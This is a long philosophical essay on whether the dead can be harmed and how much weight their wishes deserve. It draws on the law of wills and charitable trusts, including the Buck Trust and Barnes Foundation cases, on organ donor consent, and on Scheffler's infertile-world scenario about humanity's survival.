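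Someone might instead rank everything that happens in life above everything that happens after it, so that no number of insults could outweigh Rosa's good years. But then sparing her a barely noticeable dip in a moment of euphoria would matter more than sparing her any amount of posthumous disgrace. If posthumous harm were that trivial, the idea would hardly be worth defending. Kultgen also denies that each insult could do less damage than the last, since Rosa's wish stays the same and the insults are all alike. Kultgen concludes that we should give up the idea of posthumous harm.

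This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up insults one at a time, but less so if each wish has a fixed weight and its fulfilment is scored from 0 to 1, as in the sum for Ruth, Owen, Pilar and Karl. Michael's wish for a faithful partner might then score 0.9 and Dwight's 0.2, while Rosa could never lose more than the small weight of her one wish. Kultgen would still ask why the millionth insult does less damage than the first. A defender can reply that Rosa wanted a certain kind of reputation, and after a thousand years of being called the Antichrist she has very little of it left to lose.

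The difficulty also has more to do with repetition than with death. In one of Kultgen's own examples, an enemy secretly slanders a travelling salesman in town after town for thirty years, all while the salesman is alive. Humanity can die out only once, so someone who wants it to survive isn't exposed to an endless series of small losses.

### Wishes abandoned and wishes cut short

Richard Brandt raised a different objection. He imagined that his six-year-old son had decided to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Suppose that when the son turns fifty, he no longer wants to go. It would be silly to hold him to it, and Brandt observed that we generally pay no attention to our own past desires. This casts doubt on whether the wishes of the dead matter, because people no longer have those wishes once they die.

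Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and some readers have taken this to imply that it does not matter whether the wishes of the dead are fulfilled. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, thinks that this inference rests on an equivocation and that Parfit can resist it. It is easy to confuse ceasing to care about something with ceasing to exist.

Many plans depend on still wanting the thing when the time comes, which explains part of Brandt's case. If you plan an evening walk and then don't feel like it, you lose nothing by staying in. Some wishes also depend on being alive to enjoy the result. But as Heathwood points out, nobody's wish to be cremated depends on still wanting it after death.

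Suppose the boy had said he wanted the ride at fifty even if he no longer wanted it by then. His wish would have been as unconditional as a wish to be cremated, but it would still be silly to put a reluctant man of fifty on a roller coaster. David Boonin, who argues that events after a person's death can harm that person, accepts that missing the ride is bad for such a man's life as a whole. But it isn't bad for the rest of his life, which is what people usually consider when they plan a birthday.

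Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, argues that this isn't enough. In Asker's example, Alex wants his family to read Maya Angelou's poem "Still I Rise" at his funeral. After careful thought, he decides he wants her "On Aging" instead, and then he dies. He has no remaining life for either reading to affect. If both wishes count toward his life as a whole and are equally strong, the family does equally well by him whichever poem they read, yet they clearly ought to read "On Aging".

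Asker therefore proposes that frustrating a person's wish harms her unless she has abandoned it by then. Abandoning a wish means changing one's mind about it, and dying doesn't involve that. Asker compares this with a promise, which loses its force if the person you made it to tells you not to bother, but not obviously if that person dies.

One of Parfit's examples seems to count against this. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and makes his wife promise not to let him keep it from the poor. By the time he inherits it, he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to release him from the plan. Many people feel that she should refuse, even though he no longer wants to give the land away. Asker thinks this is because giving the land to the poor would be good. If he had first wanted to keep the land and later wanted to give it away, far fewer people would think she should refuse.

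A holist could say the same about a dead person's wish for humanity to last. Perhaps honouring that wish seems important only because humanity's survival seems good anyway.

Boonin finds the distinction between losing a wish and abandoning it arbitrary, and a case from Heathwood supports him. In it, Brandt's son stops wanting the ride because he hit his head, not because he changed his mind, and we can still ignore the wish on his fiftieth birthday. But Asker describes a man who chooses a poem for his eightieth birthday and then has a stroke that leaves him unable to have wishes about poetry. His family should surely still read the poem. The difference may be that Brandt's son has gone on to want other things, while the man who had the stroke, like the dead, has not.

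So a wish that death cuts short is quite different from one that its owner gave up. But the dead can't reconsider, which creates a problem for rules like Asker's. Portmore objected that if someone kept switching his wish between two poems, the accident of when he died would settle which wish counted. Asker can exclude such cases by requiring wishes to be stable, but that wouldn't exclude a man who died in 1500 with a firm, lifelong wish that his descendants persecute heretics. He might have given it up if he had lived among people who had given up such wishes. Asker thinks it plausible that only people's actual changes of mind affect how well their lives went, in which case the man's wish still counts.

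### How much say the dead should have

By rough estimates, about 100 billion people have died and about 8 billion are alive. Suppose a quarter of the dead wanted their descendants to keep the family religion, with a weight of 2, and everyone alive wants to choose their own religion, with a weight of 5. The dead then outweigh the living by 50 billion points to 40 billion. Suppose also that half of the dead wanted their descendants to carry on indefinitely, with a weight of 1, and that 6 billion of the living want humanity to survive, with a weight of 2. The dead then supply 50 billion of the 62 billion points in favour of humanity's survival.

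| Weight given to the dead | Keeping the family religion, against free choice (billions) | Support for humanity's survival (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 to 40 | 62 |
| Half | 25 to 40 | 37 |
| None | 0 to 40 | 12 |

In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen considers three general positions that someone who wants to fulfil preferences might take on past ones, and argues that each creates new problems. An individualist who gives the preferences of the dead full weight gets over five times as much support for humanity's survival as one who ignores them. But she also has to let those preferences decide her religion. She could try to exclude wishes about how other people live, but a wish that there be people in 2500 is also about other people.

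Giving the wishes of the dead less weight needs some justification. Scarre suggests that Priam would probably have cared less about the fall of Troy if it had come a century after his death, whereas a poet who hopes for immortal fame may care more about the distant future than the near one. But the timing of an event affects how strong a person's wish about it was while alive, and gives no reason to reduce the weight of that wish further.

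Heathwood considers a better reason why we might ignore the harm to the founder when deciding what to do now. If he suffered it while he was alive, it is already over. Parfit imagined a patient who can't remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. The patient would much rather have had the ten hours, because they are over. But Heathwood isn't sure that other people should share the patient's preference, or that it extends to harms nobody feels. Even if it does, past harms might still count for something.

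Halving everyone's weight at death wouldn't settle the matter for good, because the number of dead people keeps growing. A yearly discount would. If 60 million people die every year and each person's weight falls by 1 per cent a year after death, the dead can never count for more than 6 billion living people:

60 million × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 60 million ÷ 0.01 = 6 billion

The same discount would apply to people alive now. In the town of 100,000 where Irena lives, everyone's wishes for humanity to last had a total weight of 180,070. Five hundred years after the townspeople died, that weight would be about 1,180. A discount that stops our ancestors from outvoting us would also leave us with almost no say in what our descendants do.

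If the dead don't count morally, nobody alive today has any stake in what happens in 2450. The people alive then may no longer care whether anyone comes after them, perhaps because technology has changed what they want. An individualist would then have no grounds for objecting if humanity ended painlessly.

She could instead count only the wishes of people alive when a decision is made. People now choosing how much to spend on preventing pandemics have wishes about the year 2500, and she can give those wishes full weight without having to count the wishes of people who lived in 1500. This is hard to defend on the welfare reading. If a pandemic in 2450 would be bad for Irena, then the spread of religious freedom was bad for the man who wanted his descendants to persecute heretics. The restriction makes more sense on the respect reading, because people who share a decision owe one another a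 say in it. But a promise to a dying friend would then lapse at the friend's death unless something other than the friend's wishes kept it in force, and hardly anyone thinks of a will that way.

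## Wills, charitable trusts and the limits the law sets on the dead

A will takes effect only after the person who wrote it has died and can no longer enjoy the result or change her mind. If a woman leaves her house to a friend, her son usually can't keep it on the grounds that she will never know. Her executor has to give the friend the house, and a court will make him do so if he refuses. Anyone who thinks that only the wishes of the living count needs to explain why nearly everyone accepts this.

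Most executors finish their work within a few years, but a trust can bind people for much longer. The donor gives property to trustees, who must use it as she directed, either for particular people, such as her grandchildren, or for a charitable purpose, such as education. If the trustees of a private trust ignore her instructions, the grandchildren can sue. A charitable trust may have no beneficiary who can sue, so in the United States the state attorney general can enforce it on the public's behalf. Many donors want these arrangements to last. Tait (2015), in *The Secret Economy of Charitable Giving*, cites a 2004 survey in which 69 per cent of foundations expected to continue forever.

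### Lives in being, plus 21 years

English judges began to limit private arrangements of this kind at the end of the seventeenth century, to stop one generation from controlling what later ones did with family property. Their rule against perpetuities sets a deadline for a future right to property to vest, which roughly means settling who gets it. The classic deadline is 21 years after the death of some relevant person who was alive when the gift took effect.

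The Ministry of Justice's notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009) illustrate the rule with two gifts. If a man's will leaves money to the first of Ann's children to reach 21, the gift is valid, because any child Ann has will reach 21, if at all, within 21 years of her death. If he instead leaves the money to the first of her children to become a doctor, and none has yet done so, the gift is void from the start under the classic rule. Even if her eldest is already at medical school, a child of Ann's might qualify thirty years after she dies.

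Parliament added a second limit after the case of Thellusson v Woodford, which began in 1799. A rich man had directed that the income from his estate should accumulate for so long that no descendant living at his death could benefit from it. People feared that fortunes growing this way might eventually threaten the Crown's power.

Lawmakers have since relaxed both limits. From 1964, English donors could choose a fixed period of up to 80 years, and courts could wait to see whether a gift vested in time instead of striking it down because it might not. The 2009 Act set a period of 125 years for most new trusts and kept a limit on accumulating income only for charitable ones. Minnesota's *Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities* allows 90 years as an alternative to the classic period, or 500 years if the trust dates from August 2025 or later. By 2003, at least seventeen American jurisdictions had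 abolished the rule for perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts (Dukeminier and Krier 2003, *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*).

These changes seem to stem from tax and business interests rather than a new respect for the dead. Dukeminier and Krier attribute the American changes mainly to a federal tax on wealth passed down in ways that skip a generation, which made very long trusts attractive to rich families. The law professor Ray Madoff says in the ABA Journal's *States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says* that states also wanted the trust business and that banking lobbyists encouraged them.

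The law enforces a donor's instruction in full until the deadline and gives no effect to interests that would vest later. A discount of 1 per cent a year would instead weaken the donor's wish gradually, leaving it with about 28 per cent of its weight after 125 years. Charitable trusts are mostly exempt from the deadline and can last for ever. A donor can therefore provide for the education of strangers for a thousand years, but in England he can't do the same for his own descendants.

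### When the terms stop working

A trust that lasts for ever will probably outlive the conditions its founder had in mind. Courts deal with this through a doctrine called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Under the traditional test, as Tait describes it, the trust must be a valid charitable trust, its purpose must have become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and the donor must have had a general wish to do good beyond the particular purpose she named. If all three hold, the court redirects the money to a similar purpose. After the frontier closed, one court did this with a fund for travellers passing through St Louis on their way to settle the West.

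The third condition requires a court to guess what the donor "would have intended if he had thought about the matter", in the words of Austin Scott, who wrote a standard treatise on trusts. Scott observed that donors rarely consider that their plans might fail. In a New Jersey case from 1961, a man had left money for scholarship loans at Amherst College to Protestant, non-Jewish boys who didn't gamble, smoke or drink. Amherst refused to accept it on those terms. The court decided that he would rather have helped Amherst students of any religion than none at all, so it struck out the religious restriction and left the rest.

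This bears on the example of the man who died in 1500 wanting his descendants to persecute heretics. Unlike Asker, judges applying cy-près consider what a dead person would have wanted in circumstances he never faced, but only after his instructions have failed. They don't ask whether that person would have become more tolerant if he had lived longer. Since 2000, model laws that many American states have adopted have made it less important to guess what a donor would have wanted, by presuming that he had a general charitable intent.

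### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck and her husband, who had no children, lived for decades in Marin County, a rich area north of San Francisco. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes five wills she made between 1961 and 1973, each of which limited her charitable gift to Marin. The last directed the money to care for the county's needy and to other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. She died in May 1975, leaving 69,156 shares in a small oil company, which her estate valued at about $11.7 million for tax. In 1979 Shell bought the company at $3,665 a share, which raised the value of her gift to $253 million.

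The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served five counties, of which Marin was the richest. In January 1984 its committee voted on whether to use an internal power to spend some of the income outside Marin. Four members voted in favour, two voted against and one abstained, but the power required a unanimous vote, so the foundation went to court instead. It argued that spending so much in Marin was "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient" when neighbouring counties needed the money more, though it did not claim that Marin had no needs left.

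John Simon, a law professor at Yale, supported the petition by appealing to what Mrs Buck would have wanted. Foundations usually serve a wider area when they have more money to spend, and Simon doubted that she would have wanted hers to be the exception. He called the rise in the share price a "posthumous surprise". But her lawyer said that she and her husband had always thought the stock was worth far more than its market price, and had told him not to sell. The lawyer insisted that she would have limited the gift to Marin however large it became.

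The trial began in February 1986. Judge Homer Thompson soon excluded evidence about needs in the other counties, which left the foundation trying to show that its own grants in Marin had been inefficient. Charities it had praised for years were furious to hear its staff criticize them. In July the foundation dropped its petition and asked to resign as trustee, but some of its supporters continued the case, so the judge still had to rule. On 15 August he held that inefficiency did not amount to impracticability, and that Mrs Buck had intended the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". The court approved more than $12 million in legal fees, which came out of the trust.

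The ruling to exclude evidence about other counties matters most for anyone adding up preferences. In the sum for Ruth, Owen, Pilar and Karl, better health could outweigh a wish about who directs civilization. Judge Thompson didn't weigh Mrs Buck's wish against the needs of people in Oakland, because those needs were irrelevant so long as the trustees could practicably do what she asked.

Dissatisfied with the case, reformers added "wasteful" to the grounds for cy-près. Tait thinks this could help trusts with more income than they can use, but it might not have changed the result in Marin. According to an official comment on the new wording, having a better use for the money isn't enough. The foundation's own consultant had reported in 1983 that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's needs.

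Mrs Buck's will limited where the trustees could spend the money but did not limit who could benefit. In 1987 the court chose three large projects for funding, including a centre for research on ageing, whose discoveries could help people anywhere. According to the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*, the trust has made more than $1 billion in grants and is now worth over $1 billion.

### The Barnes Foundation

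Albert Barnes's foundation had a different problem, a shortage of money. Barnes, a physician, collected about two thousand works of art, including many by Renoir, Cézanne and Matisse, and hung them in a gallery he had built in Lower Merion, just outside Philadelphia. His instructions were unusually exact. He required free access for working people on open days and banned receptions, tea parties, banquets and dances. The trust deed of December 1922, which ArtsJournal's *Albert Barnes' Shaken Foundation* (2023) quotes, barred the trustees from lending or selling any picture, with an exception concerning a picture's condition. Once he and his wife had died, every painting was to stay exactly where it hung.

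Barnes died in 1951. The first lawsuits tried to enforce his terms because the trustees were keeping the public out, and in 1960 Pennsylvania's highest court ordered them to let people in. Later trustees wanted to change the terms, saying that the limits on visitors, the ban on sales and years of litigation had left them unable to support the collection. In 2002 they asked a court for permission to move it to the centre of Philadelphia. Three foundations had promised to help raise $150 million if it moved there.

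Judge Stanley Ott agreed to the move in December 2004. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reported his conclusion that the Barnes needed a more accessible site to avoid going broke. He relied on a doctrine called deviation, which lets a court change how a trust operates when circumstances its founder didn't anticipate obstruct its purpose. He held that the requirement to keep the gallery in Merion was "not sacrosanct", provided that the move was the least drastic change that would achieve what Barnes wanted.

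Opponents called the Barnes Foundation's move "an act of cultural vandalism". Judge Ott held in 2008 that neither a citizens' group nor the county had standing to seek a new hearing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move*, 2008). He ruled against opponents again in 2011 (Los Angeles Times, *Barnes Foundation’s disputed relocation is upheld by judge*, 2011). The new gallery opened in 2012, five miles from the old one. Its architects copied the proportions of the rooms and the mustard-coloured cloth on the walls, and the paintings hung in the same arrangements. The Barnes Foundation (2023) announced that a court had also let it lend some works, on the ground that lending served its founder's educational mission.

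Ott's decision makes sense if a wish can be partly fulfilled. On the scale from 0 to 1, keeping the same arrangement of paintings five miles away might score 0.7, whereas breaking up the collection because the gallery went bankrupt would score close to 0. But the score depends on what Barnes cared about most, and the court had to decide what that was. Alex Johnson, a legal scholar whom Tait cites, complains that judges can determine the outcome by how they label a term. They can change a term they call administrative under the flexible doctrine of deviation, but they have to meet the stricter test for cy-près to change one they call part of the purpose.

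According to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage*, Barnes's will provided that if the museum couldn't sustain itself, an existing institution in Philadelphia or its suburbs should take over. This suggests that he could have tolerated a move to the city. It also makes it harder to say that he hadn't anticipated the circumstances the trustees faced.

### A signed donor card

A person's body seems even more clearly her own than her paintings, but her instructions about it are often less secure. In Israel, someone who signs a donor card can agree to give all her organs, exclude some, or ask doctors to consult her family or a religious authority. In practice, according to *Israel's 2008 Organ Transplant Law*, doctors take nothing if the family protests, even if she agreed to give everything without consultation. If she hasn't consented and doctors can't find any relatives, they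 don't take her organs either.

Wales has a "soft opt-out" system, which treats most adults who recorded no decision as willing to donate their organs but still involves their families. A decision to donate can be hard to carry out there too. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* includes specialist nurses' accounts of such difficulties. In one case, a woman had joined the donor register about ten years earlier, but her family said she had recently changed her mind. In another, a daughter's account of a conversation with her mother the week before astonished a relative who had always presumed that the mother wanted to donate.

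Following a person's last known decision fits Asker's rule that an abandoned wish no longer counts. But it also gives a relative who dislikes donation an easy way to prevent it, since nobody can check with the patient. The Welsh system didn't record these cases as families overriding a decision, so the official count of overrides would not have included them.

Families can also override a person's wish to donate organs after death. *Should We Allow Organ Donation Euthanasia?* says that doctors usually respect a family's objection even when the dead person had a donor card, but it questions whether this is ethically or legally justified. A refusal to donate is much more secure. Under the voluntary systems common in medicine, taking organs from someone who refused counts as a wrong, even if her family would have allowed it.

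### Why the living comply

One explanation is that the dead have interests, or had interests that still matter. *Consenting options for posthumous organ donation*, a survey of 698 adults in Riyadh, distinguishes experiential interests, which can be fulfilled only during life, from critical interests, such as having a good reputation, which can outlast death. According to *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation*, some scholars in the debate over organs defend this idea by appealing to Feinberg and Pitcher's ante-mortem person, the person as they were before death.

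This explains why judges try so hard to work out what a donor wanted, and why doctors' duty of confidentiality continues after a patient dies. But it doesn't explain the rule against perpetuities. If Ann's friend had an interest in helping the first of her children to become a doctor, that interest doesn't disappear just because the child might take too long to qualify. Nor does it explain why a trust can last for ever if it's for charity but not if it's for the donor's grandchildren, since people often care more about their grandchildren than about charities.

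According to the assurance explanation, following wills benefits the living. You want people to follow your will, and you can count on this only if people generally follow wills. An executor who carries out your neighbour's will therefore helps you and everyone else with plans of their own, even if he can do nothing for the neighbour. In November 1986, three months after the Buck ruling, community foundations placed an advertisement in the *New York Times Book Review* offering donors "the assurance that your gift will live on in perpetuity". Dale notes that the advertisement left out the powers many of these foundations had to change a gift's purpose. When Ott let the Barnes collection move, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* (2005) also considered what the decision would mean for living donors.

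Someone who counts only the wishes of people alive at the time of a decision can also use assurance to argue that the living have a stake in whether people keep promises to the dying. But breaking a promise that nobody else heard wouldn't make anyone less confident in such promises, and most people think it would still be wrong.

Individual preferences can partly explain why the law limits how long the dead can control property. People want to control their own property after they die, but they don't want their great-grandparents to control it now, and a time limit partly satisfies both preferences. The legal scholar Lewis Simes defended the limits as a fair balance between the desires of present and later generations. John Langbein, another scholar of trusts, called this "a slogan, not an explanation", and it doesn't establish whether the limit should be 90 years or 500.

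A deeper problem with relying on assurance alone is that Mrs Buck wanted the money to help Marin, not merely to believe that it would. If confidence were all that mattered, a foundation could serve donors well by making convincing promises and secretly breaking them once the donors have died. The father who wrongly thinks his daughter's plane has landed is fully assured, but he also wants her to be safe.

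A third explanation is that the practice has useful effects. People may save more, give more to hospitals and quarrel less over estates if they know courts will uphold their instructions. This accounts well for the privileges of charities, since the public benefits from their work, and for cy-près, since nobody benefits from a fund for travellers who no longer exist. *Beyond Donor Intent* proposes that once a charity's terms have failed, courts should consider the charity's needs, the benefit to the public and the risk of discouraging future gifts, and stop guessing at the donor's preferences.

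The Buck ruling is hard to explain this way, because the judge refused to ask where the money would do the most good. A defender can answer that donors would give less if judges asked that question about every gift. Dale knew of no data on whether this happens, and suggested checking whether giving fell in Britain after a 1960 law made gifts much easier to redirect. Tait doubts that donors are owed so much. While they are alive, they get tax deductions, social standing and the pleasure of giving, so they have already received a lot in return by the time a court changes their terms.

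None of the explanations accounts well for hospitals letting families override a signed donor card. If the dead have interests, the patient's consent should count as much as her refusal would have. People who sign cards presumably want assurance that doctors will act on them, and more transplants would save lives. Hospitals may fear that a public dispute with a grieving family would discourage other people from donating. A simpler possibility is that hospitals defer to the family because the family is there to object and the patient can't.

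### Property, body and name

The wishes that the law protects after death are mostly about what belonged to the person, first her property and then her body. The law protects her reputation less consistently. Doctors must still keep her secrets, but English and American law generally doesn't let anyone sue for libel of the dead, so Rosa's neighbours could legally go on calling her the Antichrist.

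The law enforces wishes about how other people live mainly when they are attached to property. In another of the Ministry of Justice's examples, a donor puts a piano in trust for her grandchildren on condition that none of them becomes a solicitor by the age of 30. If one does, the piano goes to a charity. The donor can give her grandchildren a small financial reason not to become solicitors, but she can't forbid it. If the law is any guide, the man who died in 1500 could leave his money to the church but would have no say over whom his descendants persecute.

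This is of limited help to an individualist who wants to count Joan's hope that humanity will still exist in 2500. If Joan leaves £10,000 to a charity that works to prevent pandemics, the law will hold the charity to her purpose for as long as the money lasts, but if she leaves nothing, no court will take any notice of her hope. Mrs Buck could direct hundreds of millions of dollars to Marin because she owned oil shares, while plenty of people who loved the place as much had no effect on it. The legal force of a person's wishes is therefore a poor measure of how strongly that person cares, which is what the weights in the individualist's sum are supposed to measure.

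Joan's hope that humanity survives can still have moral weight, even though it leaves a court nothing to supervise. A judge can tell whether trustees have spent a fund in Marin, but a hope involves no fund or trustee. Still, the law gives people authority after death over things that were theirs, and humanity's future never belonged to Joan. Her closest equivalent to a legal say in it is her vote, which she loses when she dies.

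## The infertile world and what people want for a future without them

Irena, Samuel and Joan all want humanity to last, but they may not want it for its own sake. Irena might want it only because her work would otherwise come to nothing. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, which later became part of the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) imagined two catastrophes that help to separate concern for humanity itself from concern for things that depend on its survival. Scheffler, who doesn't believe that anyone survives death, uses "the afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own has ended.

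### Doomsday and infertility

In the first scenario, you live to a normal age, but you know that a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler doubts that many people would be indifferent because they would already be dead. He also doubts that they would calculate whether the end of all joy outweighed the end of all torture. They would feel dismay and would probably lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for instance, would have reason to stop, because a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly.

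Some of this dismay would be for your friends and children, whom the asteroid kills. The second scenario, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, leaves them unharmed. Nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still live a full life, but no one will follow them. In the novel, suicides increase, boredom becomes widespread, and the government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex in case fertility returns.

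Scheffler leaves the details open, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He allows that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably still matter a good deal.

Scheffler concludes from this that our egoism has limits, because in one respect the arrival of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die before very long, and the world doesn't treat that as a crisis. Infertility would add only that no new people come into existence, yet it would strike people as a catastrophe. Scheffler doesn't think this is just because the last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age, since he finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity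 calmly if robots could do the nursing. He doesn't think shock explains the reaction either, since people who grew up knowing they were the last might never gain much confidence in what they did.

Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who wrote commentaries for the book, replied that the reason is still self-regarding. Each of us wants to go on finding life worthwhile, and needs successors for that. Scheffler accepts much of this, because he mainly argues that we depend on future people, not that we would do a great deal for them. Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book in the Boston Review, points out that such a reason might extend only a few generations ahead. Someone who needed successors only to find her own life worthwhile could accept ruinous climate change if it came late enough, so Joan's hope for the year 2500 would need some other explanation.

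Scheffler also writes about the limits of "individualism", by which he means that people value things while assuming that human life will continue, so that even a solitary hobby may depend on it. Someone who is an individualist in a different sense, holding that outcomes are good or bad only for individuals, can agree. If Scheffler is right, each person has more to lose from humanity's end than she realizes, which strengthens the individualist's explanation.

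The harder question is whether people value humanity's survival only as a condition of other things they value. Johnston objects that a condition of everything we value isn't more important than those things. If it were, the Big Bang would matter more to us than our families. Scheffler had anticipated a similar objection about oxygen. He answers that people want humanity to survive for its own sake, and that its end would give them a reason to think cancer research pointless, whereas a lack of oxygen would just kill them. This answer works only if people do want humanity to survive for its own sake, and it isn't obvious what they would be wishing for.

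### Wishes with conditions

Bernard Williams distinguished desires that depend on the person's being alive from categorical desires, which don't. Gorman (2016) gives an example of the first kind: wanting to keep wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties, which is no reason to try to reach ninety. According to *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* (2015), a categorical desire must meet a second condition, which is that it gives the person a reason to go on living. Irena's wish meets both conditions, because her warning systems still need her. Joan's wish doesn't depend on her being alive, but it gives her no reason to go on living, since humanity will do about as well without her. Only the first condition matters for an event after her death.

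Being alive is only one condition a desire can have. In *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley proposed that every desire has an object and a condition. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, neither satisfied nor frustrated, much as a conditional bet is off if its condition isn't met. Their examples are a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas and someone who wants an ice cream later if he still feels like one. The child loses nothing if there is no Santa, and neither does the other person if his craving passes.

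People can mistake a desire for a conditional one. A desire is cancelled when going without its object is no longer bad in any way from the person's own point of view. Someone who wants tea with sugar, and finds there is no sugar, hasn't had a desire for tea cancelled. She wanted the two together and didn't get them. Someone who wants Bob to be happy, but not if it takes a billion deaths, still wants him to be happy when it does. Her wish is outweighed, and she will be sorry for Bob.

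People who say "I want humanity to flourish" may attach various conditions to the wish that they rarely mention. Suppose first that Joan wants humanity to flourish only if she is there to see it. The infertile world may frustrate her wish while she lives, because an apathetic population isn't flourishing. Her wish is cancelled when she dies, so humanity's end a few decades later is no loss to her.

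Suppose instead that Joan wants it only if she still cares. This could mean that she must have the wish at the time, as with the ice cream, in which case her death cancels it. Or it could mean only that she mustn't have changed her mind. Asker applies this second rule to the wishes of the dead, and under it Joan's wish still counts. Despair might make people in the infertile world stop caring, but Scheffler expects them to go on caring, since the lack of successors could hardly depress them unless it still mattered to them.

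A third possibility is that Joan wants humanity to flourish if the people of the future share her values. Few people would welcome just any human future. Johnston says that a future in which Mafia-like families fought across the galaxy, or everyone did nothing but take part in reality shows, would demoralize him at least as much as no future at all. If sharing Joan's values is a true condition, the infertile world cancels her wish, because there is nobody to share them. But she may instead want there to be people who share her values, as one wants tea with sugar, and then the infertile world frustrates her wish completely. We can find out which she means by asking whether she would mind if there were nobody. Most people who add this proviso probably would. Scheffler thinks that people's concern goes beyond their values, because they want humanity to survive even though they know that later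 generations will believe things they would dislike.

Finally, Joan may want humanity to flourish whatever happens, and the infertile world frustrates that wish. The wish need not override everything else she cares about. If the only way to keep humanity going were to force the last few fertile women to bear children, she might prefer that humanity end, but she would still think something had been lost.

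| Joan wants humanity to flourish | Effect on her wish if humanity ends after her death |
|---|---|
| If she is there to see it | Cancelled |
| If she still has the wish at the time | Cancelled |
| Unless she has changed her mind | Frustrated, if she hasn't |
| If future people share her values | Cancelled |
| With people who share her values | Frustrated |
| Whatever happens | Frustrated |

Cancelled wishes complicate the individualist's arithmetic, because the sum for Ruth, Owen, Pilar and Karl gave a frustrated wish a score of 0, which is also the natural score for a cancelled one. *Desires with Presuppositions* considers counting fulfilled desires as good, frustrated ones as bad and cancelled ones as neither. With scores of 1, −1 and 0, and Joan's usual weight of 1, the infertile world is worse for her than a flourishing future by 2 if her wish is frustrated and by 1 if it is cancelled.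 Even a difference of 1 seems too large. Although a gambler whose bet is called off is worse off than if she had won, a man who no longer feels like ice cream isn't worse off for lacking the craving. The individualist could avoid this problem by leaving a wish out of the comparison if either outcome would cancel it.

Not everyone thinks that desires can be cancelled. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, discusses Tom, who wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. McDaniel and Bradley deny that this satisfied his earlier desire. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has more than one meaning. What Tom wanted did come true, but eating didn't end his hunger, because it had already gone. Only the first meaning can apply to wishes about the year 2500, since nothing that happens then can end a dead person's desire. If Shaw is right, we can still ask whether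 Joan got what she wanted, but we need some other reason to ignore wishes she had dropped.

### Infertility that nobody discovers

People who know that humanity is about to end can be worse off in two ways. They suffer distress, including the apathy that Scheffler describes, and they don't get what they wanted. His scenarios involve both. Niko Kolodny suggested to him a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living to old age while humanity ends with you. Even this choice doesn't fully separate the two, because someone might give up the extra years for humanity's sake or because she expected them to be miserable.

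We can separate them better by comparing a catastrophe that is announced with one that stays secret. Suppose an undetectable virus has already ensured that everyone born after 2150 will be sterile, so the last births take place around 2200 and the last people die around 2300. In one version, scientists discover and announce this tomorrow, and in the other, nobody finds out until everyone alive today has died. The last generations learn the truth in both versions, so their suffering can be the same. Only people alive between now and the later discovery need have different experiences.

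In the secret version, Irena, Samuel and Joan all die contented, although each hoped humanity would exist in 2500 and it won't. Irena's work may still protect people for two more centuries. Samuel also wanted his descendants to have a world to live in. If he meant a good world for whatever descendants he turned out to have, the virus needn't frustrate his wish, since they may all have one until the line runs out. If he wanted the line to continue, the virus does frustrate his wish.

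The difference can be large. In the town of 100,000 where Irena lives, wishes for humanity to last had a total weight of 180,070. Suppose the announcement also caused each resident distress worth 4. On a preference theory that counts every wish, the town would lose 580,070 in the announced version and 180,070, a little under a third as much, in the secret one. On Heathwood's awareness requirement, it would lose nothing in the secret version. A hedonist would count only the 400,000 in distress and conclude that the announcement did all the harm to people alive today. A holist would say that humanity's end was equally bad in both versions.

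These figures are invented, but they show a problem with using the infertile world to measure how much people care about humanity. The people in James's novel are miserable because they have found out about the infertility. Their misery could be far greater than the strength of the wish that caused it, just as a small worry can ruin a whole night's sleep.

Scheffler would say the distress is still informative, because nobody would be distressed by humanity's end unless it mattered to them. He also imagines an all-powerful being that offers people in the infertile world a choice between restoring future generations and giving everyone a drug that makes them believe falsely that there will be some. Either would end the despair, but he thinks people wouldn't regard the two as equally good. If so, they want there to be successors, and not only the comfort of believing in them. A hedonist can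 dismiss this preference as a useful habit, as with the experience machine.

People might also prefer real successors because those successors would enjoy being alive. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman separates this reason from the wish for humanity to last by imagining a distant planet where we have excellent evidence that intelligent life will appear in 2030 and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. Then we learn that a black hole will destroy the planet just before that life appears. Timmerman thinks some regret is appropriate, even though no existing person is worse off, because the world will contain much less good than we reasonably expected. Someone who believed that only experiences have value could feel the same regret about the infertile world, so Timmerman thinks Scheffler is too quick to infer from people's dismay that they value something besides experience.

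This regret doesn't help an individualist who asks for whom the loss is bad, since the aliens never exist. But it could account for some of the horror she wanted to explain by people's preferences. Presumably most people would mind the end of humanity much more than the loss of the aliens, even if the same number of happy lives were at stake. Their preferences about humanity could explain that difference.

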